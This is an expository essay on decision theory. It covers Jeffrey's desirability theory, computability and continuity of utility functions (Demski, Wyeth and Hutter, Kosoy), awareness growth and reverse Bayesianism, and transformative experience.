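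Some people find Jeffrey's theory a poor description of how they think. One of Demski's readers said that to judge an action, he considers what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be, and that Jeffrey's single number hides these steps. Demski answered that an outcome in Savage's theory includes everything the agent cares about, which is a lot to imagine. People who avoid this by using small worlds, as Savage suggested, need a way to enlarge a small world that is too simple and to keep different small worlds consistent. Demski thought the result would look much like Jeffrey's theory. The reader replied that we can understand a function on the real numbers without picturing each number, so an agent can have a utility function on outcomes without imagining them one by one.

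### Doing without complete worlds

The domain of desirability is a set of propositions. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B", except for any that are contradictions, because a contradiction can't be true in any way and so there is nothing to average. Standard probability theory treats propositions as sets of worlds, but in Jeffrey's theory we can start with the propositions themselves. A complete world would then be a proposition specific enough to settle the truth of every other proposition, and the averaging rule doesn't require one to exist.

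Bolker's axioms exclude such propositions by requiring the set of propositions to be atomless, which means that for every proposition in the domain there is a strictly more specific one that could still be true. "She swims and gets cramp" can be divided by whether she drowns, each part by whether it is raining, and so on without end. We could still define a world as an endless, consistent list in which every proposition is marked true or false. But no single proposition in the domain would be equivalent to the whole list, and the agent would not have to value the list.

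Demski thinks this is a natural picture of human thought, because people never finish imagining a world. They can always add another fact, and they learned about atoms and quarks without having to revise everything else they believed. In his view, someone who adds "and there is nothing more to say" has only added one more proposition.

Jeffrey's agent also has fewer strange things to compare than Savage's. Savage's cook had to rank acts she could never perform. Broome gives the example of a gamble that produces fine weather if a coin lands heads. No coin can control the weather, so an agent has to suspend her beliefs about what causes what to rank this gamble. In Jeffrey's theory she keeps those beliefs, and when she combines two propositions with "or", each keeps the probability she already gives it. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

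### Why probabilities are less definite

Leaving out those gambles loses the information in the agent's preferences between them. Savage's theorem yields one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale and zero point. Bolker's theorem also yields a probability function and a desirability function, but other pairs may represent the same preferences. The table shows an invented example about tomorrow's weather.

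| Proposition | Probability, first pair | Desirability, first pair | Probability, second pair | Desirability, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both pairs satisfy the averaging rule and rank the six propositions in the same order, with "cloud" and "sun or rain" tied. But sun and rain are equally likely in the first pair, while sun is three times as likely as rain in the second. To make the example atomless, we can suppose that each kind of weather divides endlessly into equally good varieties.

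There is a general recipe for such pairs. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", to 0. Then for any a > 0 and any c that keeps 1 + c·des(A) positive for every A, the functions

P′(A) = P(A)·[1 + c·des(A)]

des′(A) = a·des(A) / [1 + c·des(A)]

represent the same preferences as P and des. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.5.

Savage's bets would distinguish the two pairs, because only a person with the second probabilities would rather bet on sun than on rain. Jeffrey's theory also allows one way to compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is better than both and incompatible with them. Then "A or C" is better than "B or C" exactly when A is less likely than B, because a less likely A lowers the average by less. This test can't compare sun and rain, since they aren't equally desirable.

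If utilities are psychological quantities, as realists hold, the swimmer may have definite beliefs and desires that her preferences between propositions don't reveal. But a constructivist who relies only on these preferences must conclude that there is no fact about whether she thinks sun is more likely than rain. Preferences do determine unique probabilities if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 then makes 1 + c·des(A) negative for some A. Broome notes that nobody has explained in intuitive terms what makes an agent's preferences unbounded.

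### Good news and good decisions

The main objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it treats acts as evidence. Broome illustrates this with two twins who think alike and care only about themselves. Each must be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5; if both are nasty, each gets 1; and if only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one twin thinks there is a 90% chance that her sister will do the same as she does. Then

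des(nice) = 0.9·5 + 0.1·0 = 4.5

des(nasty) = 0.9·1 + 0.1·7 = 1.6

An agent who maximises desirability is therefore nice. But most people think a selfish twin should be nasty, since she then gets more whatever her sister does (7 instead of 5 if her sister is nice, 1 instead of 0 if her sister is nasty). Being nice would be a sign that her sister is nice too, but it wouldn't cause her sister to be nice.

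Broome accepts that this may be a serious flaw in a theory of decision but denies that it is one in a theory of value. If the twin learned that she was going to be nice, she would have good reason to be pleased, because her sister would probably be nice too. On this view, propositions can still be the objects of desire, and their desirability measures how good it would be if they were true, though choosing an act may require something more.

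### A button with no deadline

Demski's objection to the third part of reductive utility, computability, uses an example called the procrastination paradox. An agent can push a button on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, no matter which day, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each history as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent pushes the button and a 0 for every other day.

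Demski calls a utility function on such strings computable if some program can approximate it as closely as we like. Given a history and a margin of error, the program must stop after reading some of the digits and print a number within that margin of the true utility.

No program can do this for the button, even with a margin of 1. On the history 0000…, in which the agent never pushes the button, the utility is −10, so the program would have to stop and print a number between −11 and −9. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, none beyond some day n. It would read the same digits and print the same number on a history with zeros up to day n and a 1 on day n + 1. But the utility of that history is 10, so the answer would be wrong by at least 19.

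The same argument works for any margin below 10. A program that always prints 0 is wrong by exactly 10, and no program can guarantee a smaller error.

It also leads to a general result. Suppose a program approximates the utility of a history h to within ε after reading no further than day n. It must print the same number for every history h′ that matches h up to day n, so

|u(h) − u(h′)| ≤ 2ε

We can therefore make the utilities of h and h′ as close as we like by requiring the histories to match for long enough. A function with this property is continuous, so every computable utility function on infinite histories is continuous. The converse is false, because a function that gives every history the same uncomputable number is continuous but not computable.

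Discounted rewards are a familiar example of a continuous utility. If each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and the days have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after day n is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ. We could also make the button's utility continuous by letting the value of pushing it fall towards −10 the longer the agent waits, but this would change the original preference, because the agent would then care which day it chose.

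A continuous function on strings of this kind must also have an upper and a lower limit. This excludes the St Petersburg game, in which a player's winnings double, with no maximum, each time a coin lands heads, and the game ends when it lands tails.

One reader thought Demski had described the worlds in an inconvenient way. If there are only two worlds, one in which the agent pushes the button and one in which it never does, a program can compute the utility. Demski answered that an agent can only observe what happens each day, so its description of the world has to include the days. He challenged another reader to find a language that makes the utility computable, describes every history, and has no meaningless strings. Adding a digit at the front that is 1 if the agent ever pushes the button makes the utility easy to compute, but the string 1000… is then meaningless, because the first digit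 means that the agent pushes the button and the rest mean that it never does.

No language can meet the challenge if a program can also work out from a description what happens on each day. For each day t, take the description of a history in which the agent first pushes the button on day t. Infinitely many of these descriptions start with the same digit, infinitely many of those have the same second digit, and so on, giving an endless string d. A program that computes the utility of d reads only finitely many of its digits. Since d shares those digits with histories worth 10, the program must print roughly 10. A program that looks up a particular day in d also reads only finitely many digits, and d shares those with histories in which the first push comes later, so it must print "no push". So d would describe a history that is worth 10 even though the agent never pushes the button.

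### Continuity and the best plan

A second reason to want continuous utility functions is that without them there may be no best thing to do. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extend AIXI, the ideal learner that maximises its rewards, to utility functions on whole histories, and show that AIXI has an optimal policy if the function is continuous. A policy gives an action for every history so far, and an optimal one has the highest expected utility.

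They also give an example with a discontinuous function and no optimal policy. An agent can act or wait at each step. Its only reward is 1 − 1/t, received when it first acts, at step t. Acting at step 2 is worth 0.5, at step 10 0.9, and at step 11 slightly more. Whenever the agent plans to act, it would do better to wait one more step, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

Continuity prevents this when there are finitely many actions and percepts. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many then agree about the first step, infinitely many of those also agree about the second, and so on. Making the agreed choice at each step gives a limit policy. If utility is continuous and the values of the policies in the sequence approach the best achievable value, the limit policy achieves it. In the example, the values of "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on approach 1, but the limit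 of these policies is "never act", which is worth 0. If never acting were worth 1, the function would be continuous and never acting would be the best policy.

Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. The utility function in Demski's button example is discontinuous, yet an agent that pushes the button today gets the maximum utility of 10.

### Histories that stop

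So far every history has been infinite, but some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing percepts at some point. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1.

Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the domain of the utility function must include finite histories as well as infinite ones. Or it could represent ignorance about what happens next, in which case the agent considers every way of sharing the missing probability among the possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. The resulting value is called a Choquet integral.

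They illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent can take a cautious action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2. Each risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

An agent that is always cautious gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If a history that stops earns nothing more, its expected utility is

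Σ 2⁻ᵗ·2⁻ᵗ·2 = 2·(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The cautious policy is therefore better. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher than 2/3, without calculating it. The history stops after exactly t rewards with probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, where t can be 0. By then the agent has earned 2·(1 − 2⁻ᵗ). The lowest reward that ever occurs in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation adds another 2⁻ᵗ, for a total of 2 − 2⁻ᵗ. The Choquet value is then

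Σ 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾·(2 − 2⁻ᵗ) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

| Policy | Value if stopped histories earn nothing more | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The risky policy now beats the cautious one. Even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which is all the cautious agent ever gets, so the risk can't leave the agent worse off. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would give no reward and the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two methods agree whenever the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative.

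The value of a history that has stopped depends on what stopping means. If it means death, the history is a complete outcome with its own value. If it means that the continuation is unknown, the history is closer to one of Jeffrey's propositions, namely that the history begins in a certain way. Jeffrey would average over the possible continuations, but where the hypothesis gives no probabilities for them, the Choquet integral uses the worst case.

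Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death. They also say that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One technical advantage of the Choquet integral is that if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, another can approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This can fail for expected utilities under the death interpretation, for example when rewards may be negative.

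### Expectations without a computable utility function

Demski agrees that no program can compute the utility of the button for complete histories, but he doesn't think the agent needs to. The agent only needs the expected utility of propositions such as "I push the button today", and a way to update it as the days pass.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button and 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that it will first push it on day t. The chance that it will ever push the button is then 1/2, so its expected utility is 0.5·10 + 0.5·(−10) = 0. After n days without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button is

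P(ever | no push by day n) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

This probability is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten, so the expected utility falls to −3.3, −6 and −9.98. A program can calculate these values, although no program can compute the utility function they come from. Pushing the button today is worth 10, so the agent won't need to calculate many of them.

As it stands, the example breaks Bolker's atomless assumption. If the world contains only the button, "the agent never pushes it" has probability 1/2 and can't be divided into more specific propositions. We can fix this by adding something else that varies every day, such as the weather. Demski also points to axioms by Zoltan Domotor that make Jeffrey's theory much more general.

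Some readers thought that an agent could work with an uncomputable utility function without Jeffrey's approach. One of them observed that a general can tell that a move improves his chances of winning the war without calculating them. Demski replied that people can learn such judgements from experience, as game-playing programs do, but that this learning depends on feedback, which usually requires someone to evaluate the final result. Another reader described a computer that runs a program and rewards its owner if the program ever stops. It seems reasonable for the owner to want the program to stop, although no general method can determine whether it will. A sceptic replied that a payment into the owner's account is worth little to her if the program stops after her death.

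Demski prefers a version of the proposal that replaces Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. The probabilities behave like market prices, and the method adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Demski suggests adding shares whose price represents expected utility. The shares would pay out based on feedback about how well things are going, but even without feedback they would settle at a price, as collectors' items do.

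Jeffrey's agent starts with a fixed set of probabilities and revises them when it learns that something is true. This version uses logical induction, so its agent can also revise its probabilities by thinking, without observing anything new, as people often do after working through an argument.

It doesn't guarantee that the agent ever pushes the button. When waiting has some real benefit, an agent that uses logical induction may expect every day to push the button later and never push it. Its expectations are consistent but wrong, and logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. Demski treats this as a problem for the agent's builders, who could see its behaviour and tell it to push the button now. He leaves open how the agent should learn from them.

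### Kosoy's objections

In a critical review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, doubts that expectations are much easier to compute than utilities. Expectations are easy to compute in Demski's example because he chose convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that a machine operates the button. At the start, somebody picks a random computer program by tossing a coin for each digit of its code, and the machine pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps.

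We can compute how likely any pattern of pushes is over the first hundred days, because only finitely many pieces of code can affect the first hundred steps, and we can run them all. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. We can raise our estimate each time we find another program that stops, but we can never tell how far it is below the true value. The expected utility of the button is therefore uncomputable, and it stays uncomputable after any number of days without a push.

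Demski's example supports a weaker form of his claim, that computable expectations can exist without a computable utility function. Kosoy's example shows that they sometimes don't, even when every finite stretch of history has a computable probability. An agent in her example would have to rely on estimates, such as those of logical induction, with no limit on how wrong they might be.

Kosoy also asks whether we need uncomputable utility functions. She finds discontinuous ones strange and poorly motivated, partly because an optimal policy may not exist for them. She thinks theorists should thoroughly understand the simplest interesting case before they generalise, and that nobody yet understands computable utility functions that well.

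Demski replied that he wants a theory broad enough to include any preference a rational person could have, so that it doesn't exclude some human preferences by accident. Where no policy is optimal, he would accept one with a limited loss. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 100 gets 0.99, and no policy could do better by more than 0.01. He expected this approach to help with proving results about learning, but said he had not checked this.

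Kosoy agrees with Demski that a utility function on physical configurations is a bad idea, because an agent that learns new physics would have to change the domain. Her remaining objection is that Jeffrey's theory takes a set of propositions for granted. She wants to know in what language the agent builds them and how it revises their desirabilities after an observation, and she wants proofs that such agents do well. Without these, she considers the theory only a hint of a solution. She also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, as her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to do. Someone who cares about people could have a utility function that contains a rough model of what a person is, and could learn about particles separately, as part of how the world works.

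Demski doubts that human values fit into one such model. If people value beauty that nobody ever observes, it isn't clear what kind of object in the model their utility function should apply to. People also combine outlooks that are about different things. Someone might be drawn both to classical economics, in which all value belongs to individuals, and to a hippie's view of life. There is no simple way to average the two, and reconciling them may take endless philosophical work. Desirabilities can keep changing as this work goes on, whereas a utility function on a fixed set of worlds seems to require that the work is already finished.

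Kosoy sees no reason for a theory of ideal agents to explain how to reconcile an economist with a hippie. She would describe humans as only partly consistent agents whose preferences change over time, and treat how they change as an empirical question.

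## Outcomes the agent has not conceived or experienced

People can change what they value by thinking harder, but they can only think about possibilities that occur to them. An agent may be unable to evaluate an outcome for three reasons. Its model may lack the outcome, as early industrialists' plans left out global warming. The model may include the outcome only as part of a coarser one, so that "a week at the beach" covers both sun and constant rain. Or the agent may be able to describe the outcome without knowing what it would be like, as a childless person can describe having a baby.

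### Small worlds

Coarse outcomes are the most ordinary case. Savage distinguished his simplified small worlds from the grand world, the fully detailed problem behind them. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites the two proverbs he used, that you can always look before you leap in a small world but can cross some bridges only when you come to them in a large one. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic by imagining everything that might follow from it.

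Each outcome in a small world is really a gamble over finer outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give an example based on Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests can release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, or go on uprooting the cactus by hand. With invented utilities, her problem looks like this:

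| Act | Moth would eat the cactus | Moth would not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated (10) | Cactus thrives, money wasted (0) |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives (2) | Cactus thrives (2) |

If each state has a probability of 0.5, releasing the moth is worth 5 and uprooting is worth 2, so she should release it. But "cactus eradicated" covers a future in which the moth does no further harm and one in which it goes on to destroy native plants. Suppose these are worth 10 and −10, and the second has a probability of 0.4 if the moth eats the cactus. Then

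u(cactus eradicated) = 0.6·10 + 0.4·(−10) = 2

Releasing the moth is now worth 0.5·2 + 0.5·0 = 1, and she should keep uprooting.

The mistake in the coarse table was the 10, which valued the outcome as if it always took its best form. With a 2 in that cell, the table gives the right answer without further detail. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) gives the general condition that a choice in a small world is sound if the agent would rank the acts the same way after working through the grand world. She can't work through the grand world, but when she acts on the coarse table she commits herself to the ranking she would reach there. Expected utility meets this condition whenever Jeffrey's averaging rule sets the utilities of coarse outcomes, using probabilities conditional on the act and the state.

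The weights can differ between acts. If a herbicide could also eradicate the cactus, "cactus eradicated" might be worth 10 after spraying and only 2 after releasing the moth. A theory that gives each consequence a single utility then needs a finer description that includes how the cactus died. Joyce raised a related complaint that David Lewis's causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, uses a formula that doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people really face. Stern (2017) reports this complaint in *Interventionist decision theory* and proposes a variant of the formula that does apply to them.

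Averaging also requires the agent to maximise expected utility. Under Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, cautious people can give extra weight to bad outcomes, and the recommended act can differ between the coarse and fine versions of a problem.

The conservationist in the original example couldn't have averaged anyway, because it had never occurred to her that the moth might become a pest. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* points out that Savage's theory for small worlds requires a complete list of states. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when an agent who is unaware of some possibilities still has an adequate small world. It is adequate, for example, if what she overlooks would change the expected utility of every act by the same amount. The moth's effect on native plants doesn't meet this condition, because it matters only if she releases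 the moth.

### Awareness growth

Awareness growth occurs when an agent comes to consider possibilities that its earlier model left out. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Someone who has merely forgotten about interest rates is therefore unaware of them, as is someone who lacks the concept.

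They distinguish two forms of growth. In refinement, an old possibility splits into several, as when the conservationist realises that the moth might or might not become a pest. In expansion, the agent adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether her rent will go up. If she then realises that her landlord might sell, her possibilities have expanded.

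Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the agent's states from the acts and consequences she knows about. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If she instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

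Their historical examples include syphilis, a new consequence of sex for Europeans after the discovery of the New World, and option trading, a new act that led to familiar gains and losses. People can also discover a link between acts and consequences they already know. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the water bred mosquitoes carrying yellow fever.

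Karni and Vierø's rule says that when awareness grows, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If P is the agent's probability function before the change and P⁺ the one after it, then for old possibilities A and B with positive probability

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

They derive it from conditions on preference. One of these, which they call invariant risk preferences, is that the agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. Her utilities for familiar consequences therefore stay the same when she learns of a new one.

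Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her rent will rise and a 0.4 chance that it will stay the same or fall. Renting is worth 5 to her in the first case and 10 in the second, while buying is worth 6 whatever happens. Renting has an expected utility of 0.6·5 + 0.4·10 = 7, so she prefers to rent. Now she realises that the landlord might sell, which would leave her homeless (worth 0) if she hasn't bought. If she gives this a probability of 0.2, the rule reduces the other two probabilities to 0.48 and 0.32, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2. The expected utility of renting falls to 0.48·5 + 0.32·10 + 0.2·0 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so she should buy.

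If she later hears that the landlord won't sell, Bayesian updating divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and returns her probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule reverses this update, but it doesn't determine the new probability of 0.2 or the new utility of 0. If q is the probability of a sale, renting is worth 7(1 − q), so her choice depends on whether q is above 1/7, which her earlier beliefs don't determine.

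For refinements, the same idea implies that the probabilities of the finer outcomes must add up to the probability of the original outcome. In an example that Mahtani takes from Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), someone gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2 and then realises that it might also be humid. Bradley holds that she should keep the 0.2 and divide it between the humid and dry versions.

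### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule fails when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not crossed your mind. If you had thought an affair eight times as likely as a warm friendship, it would be unreasonable to keep that ratio now.

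Refinement can have the same effect. A filmgoer is wondering whether the foreign-language film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language might be easy or hard, and that the owner, who is rather simple-minded, would choose an easy film. Since she associates easy language with thrillers, she now thinks a thriller is more likely.

A defender of the rule can divide each change into two steps, in which the agent's awareness first grows with the ratios intact, and the agent then learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a generalisation of this kind, with reverse Bayesianism as the special case where the ordinary learning adds nothing. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial in their examples, because the filmgoer receives no further evidence after thinking about the language. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020),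 Halpern and Piermont let the ratios change for a different reason, namely that an agent who makes a discovery also learns something about her own unawareness.

Steele and Stefánsson also proposed a restricted rule. The ratio of A to B must stay the same if the new possibilities are incompatible with both, or if supposing that one of the new possibilities is true would leave the ratio unchanged. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, tests the restriction with a pair of examples.

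In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" both have a probability of 0.5. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. The original rule keeps the probabilities of "a tenant" and "Bob" equal, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero. Ordinary updating can't correct this, because it never raises a probability from zero. The restricted rule avoids the problem because it requires only that Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, so you might give each of the three people a probability of 1/3.

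In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps those two equally likely. If you give Stonehenge any positive probability, the probability of heads therefore falls below 0.5, although you know the coin is fair.

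The two examples start with the same numbers and have the same logical structure, so no rule based only on numbers and structure can be right about both. You already knew that heads and tails were equally likely whatever the tails side showed, but you had no such reason to think that "the landlord" and "a tenant" were equally likely however many tenants there were. Mahtani concludes that we need to consider the agent's dispositions towards propositions she is not yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by separating two stages, in which the agent first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it. On his view, Mahtani's examples show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second.

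The source of a new possibility may matter too. If a seller tells you about a risk you had never considered, she may have mentioned it because doing so helps her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes this problem for reverse Bayesianism in games, where one player may deliberately enlarge another's set of possibilities. In its model, a principal offers contracts to someone whose costs she doesn't know. When she becomes aware of new cost levels, she keeps the old probability ratios only for levels that she still can't rule out, given the other side's incentives.

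### A utility for something unforeseen

An agent may suspect that it has overlooked something. Many models represent this suspicion with a catch-all, a proposition such as "something I have not thought of happens". Chloé de Canson argues that a rational agent may always have to leave room for one. The tenant's discovery that her landlord might sell would then refine her catch-all, and no expansion would be necessary.

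Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all covering every other way the world might be, since she would need some idea of the whole set of possibilities to know what remains. An outside observer could add one on her behalf and suppose that she gives it a probability of zero, but it would play no part in her own reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson prefer a subjective catch-all, which covers only what she suspects she may have left out. People already use vague propositions like this. A cyclist can drive to work in case of "some unusual road incident" without listing possible incidents, and a person can go to a film festival hoping to discover a genre she has never heard of.

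An agent's choice can limit how she values outcomes she hasn't conceived. One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and has never been tried on anything like the scale required. Suppose a policymaker thinks it would be 4 units better than abstaining, on average, across all the possibilities she can describe. She also thinks there is a 0.1 chance of an outcome she can't describe. If she maximises expected utility and abstains, she must expect geoengineering to be more than 36 units worse than abstaining in that case, since 0.9·4 = 3.6 and 0.1·36 = 3.6.

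This calculation assumes that she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1. If she gave it only 0.01, the same choice would imply a disadvantage of more than 396 units. Grant and Quiggin suggest in later work that an agent can base the probability on how often unforeseen outcomes have surprised her before. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory so that the agent's choices reveal both how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence and what utility she gives it. They accept that such a consequence may be unimaginable and may not exist.

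The method fails if the policymaker suspects that every possibility on her list can be divided further in some way she can't yet describe, because she then has no fully specified outcomes to compare with the rest. It works again if she can fully describe one case of a possibility. For "geoengineering causes severe smog", she might consider the case where there is smog and everything else is as usual. She could then infer her attitude to the remaining cases from the difference between her preferences about smog in general and about that case.

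Even when we can infer a utility for the catch-all, we can learn little from it about any particular surprise. The policymaker may give "something unforeseen" a very low value and then learn of a side effect she welcomes. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, this is consistent, just as it is consistent to dread a medical test and then get a good result.

### Outcomes in the agent's own language

These models still describe the agent's problem with states or outcomes that someone has to supply. Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern start instead from choices and language in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). Their objects of choice are programs. A program is either a simple action or an instruction of the form

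if t then a else b

where t is a test and a and b are programs. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that a test is just a formula in propositional logic, such as "the rent has gone up and the flat is for sale". The agent ranks the programs, and if her ranking meets suitable conditions, the theory constructs states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent it. An observer can thus check whether she acts as an expected utility maximiser without first deciding what her outcomes are.

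This construction allows for people who react differently to two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a patient accepts the program "if at least 90% of patients survive, operate, else wait" but rejects "if at most 10% of patients die, operate, else wait". In the usual theory, the two programs are the same act, so she contradicts herself. The construction can include a state in which the first test is true and the second is false. No such world is possible, but she reasons as though one were, and she can still maximise expected utility over her own states.

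*Language-based Decisions* (2021) treats states and outcomes as the same objects, described by formulas, so a program leads from one state to another. Everyone agrees that the program "set the minimum wage to $15" leads to a state where the minimum wage is $15, but people with different theories of the economy expect different states, some with more unemployment than others.

In Blume, Easley and Halpern's theory, an agent's language limits what she can value. In 1750, for example, Oscar could not write a test that separates H₂O from XYZ. The theory covers only a single moment of choice. They note a connection with research on awareness but don't explore it, so their theory doesn't cover how an agent who learns a new word should value the programs she can now write with it.

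### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that an agent may be unable to evaluate an outcome even if it has considered the outcome carefully and can describe it in detail. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it. Richard Pettigrew's example in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) is tasting Vegemite for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your point of view, including what you care about. Having a child can be both epistemically and personally transformative.

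Paul's argument about choosing to become a parent runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally by expected utility, you must assign a value to each outcome.
2. People usually want to base this choice on what having a child would be like for them.
3. You can't know what it would be like until you have one.
4. You therefore can't assign the outcome a value on that basis, and a choice that rests on such a value is not rational.

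Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, adds that the same holds for staying childless. Someone who decides against children because she imagines she would hate having them has no better grounds than someone who decides to have them because she imagines she would love it. Paul says in *The Transformative Experience* that the argument requires only that people sometimes need an experience before they can imagine it properly, so it doesn't depend on the old dispute about whether experience teaches new facts. In an interview with The Good Men Project, she agrees that expected utility theory works well for some decisions, such as choosing between familiar flavours of ice cream.

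The argument is about people who use their utilities to deliberate. For a constructivist, a person who consistently prefers having a child to not having one has a utility for having a child, whether or not she can tell by introspection why she prefers it.

Pettigrew replies that a person can treat her own utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose a woman who is considering adoption thinks that being a parent might turn out to be worth 10, 4 or −8 to her, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected utility is

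0.5·10 + 0.3·4 + 0.2·(−8) = 4.6

If staying childless is worth 4, she should adopt. In effect, she divides the coarse outcome "being a parent" into finer ones that describe how she would experience it. She doesn't have to know which description is true, just as the conservationist doesn't have to know what the moth will do.

Other people's reports are the obvious source for the probabilities. Paul points out that parents' experiences vary widely and that you can't tell from findings about large groups how you will react. That is a good reason to spread the probabilities out, but not to refuse to assign any. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa add that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones. Looking after a nephew, for example, gives partial knowledge of what parenthood is like, which is often enough to form rational beliefs about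 how desirable it would be. They conclude that such choices present no special difficulty, and that major life decisions are often hard because of other, familiar problems.

Paul answers that a person who decides this way gives up something important. She would be choosing her future from statistics about strangers instead of imagining herself in it, so the choice would not be authentically hers. She could instead choose for another reason, such as wanting to discover who she would become. The lack of authenticity may be a real loss, but this objection differs from the original one. If the woman can calculate that adopting is worth 4.6, the outcome has a utility, and the question is whether she ought to live by such calculations.

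Two other objections are more directly about the number. Some people avoid an experience because it is new, which seems reasonable, and an average over possible utilities hides this. Isaac Levi's decision theory allows a utility to be indeterminate, so parenthood might be worth anything between −8 and 10, with no probabilities assigned to those values. A cautious person could then prefer the option with a definite utility of 4.

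*The value of risk in transformative experience* argues that the risks of a transformation are part of its value. A new parent may regret the choice, or become someone she would previously have found morally objectionable. The von Neumann-Morgenstern method measures the utilities of outcomes that the agent is sure to get, so it can't accurately measure the value of running such a risk. The doctor's coin toss raised a similar difficulty, because the value of Ann's getting the dose depended partly on Bob's having had a chance.

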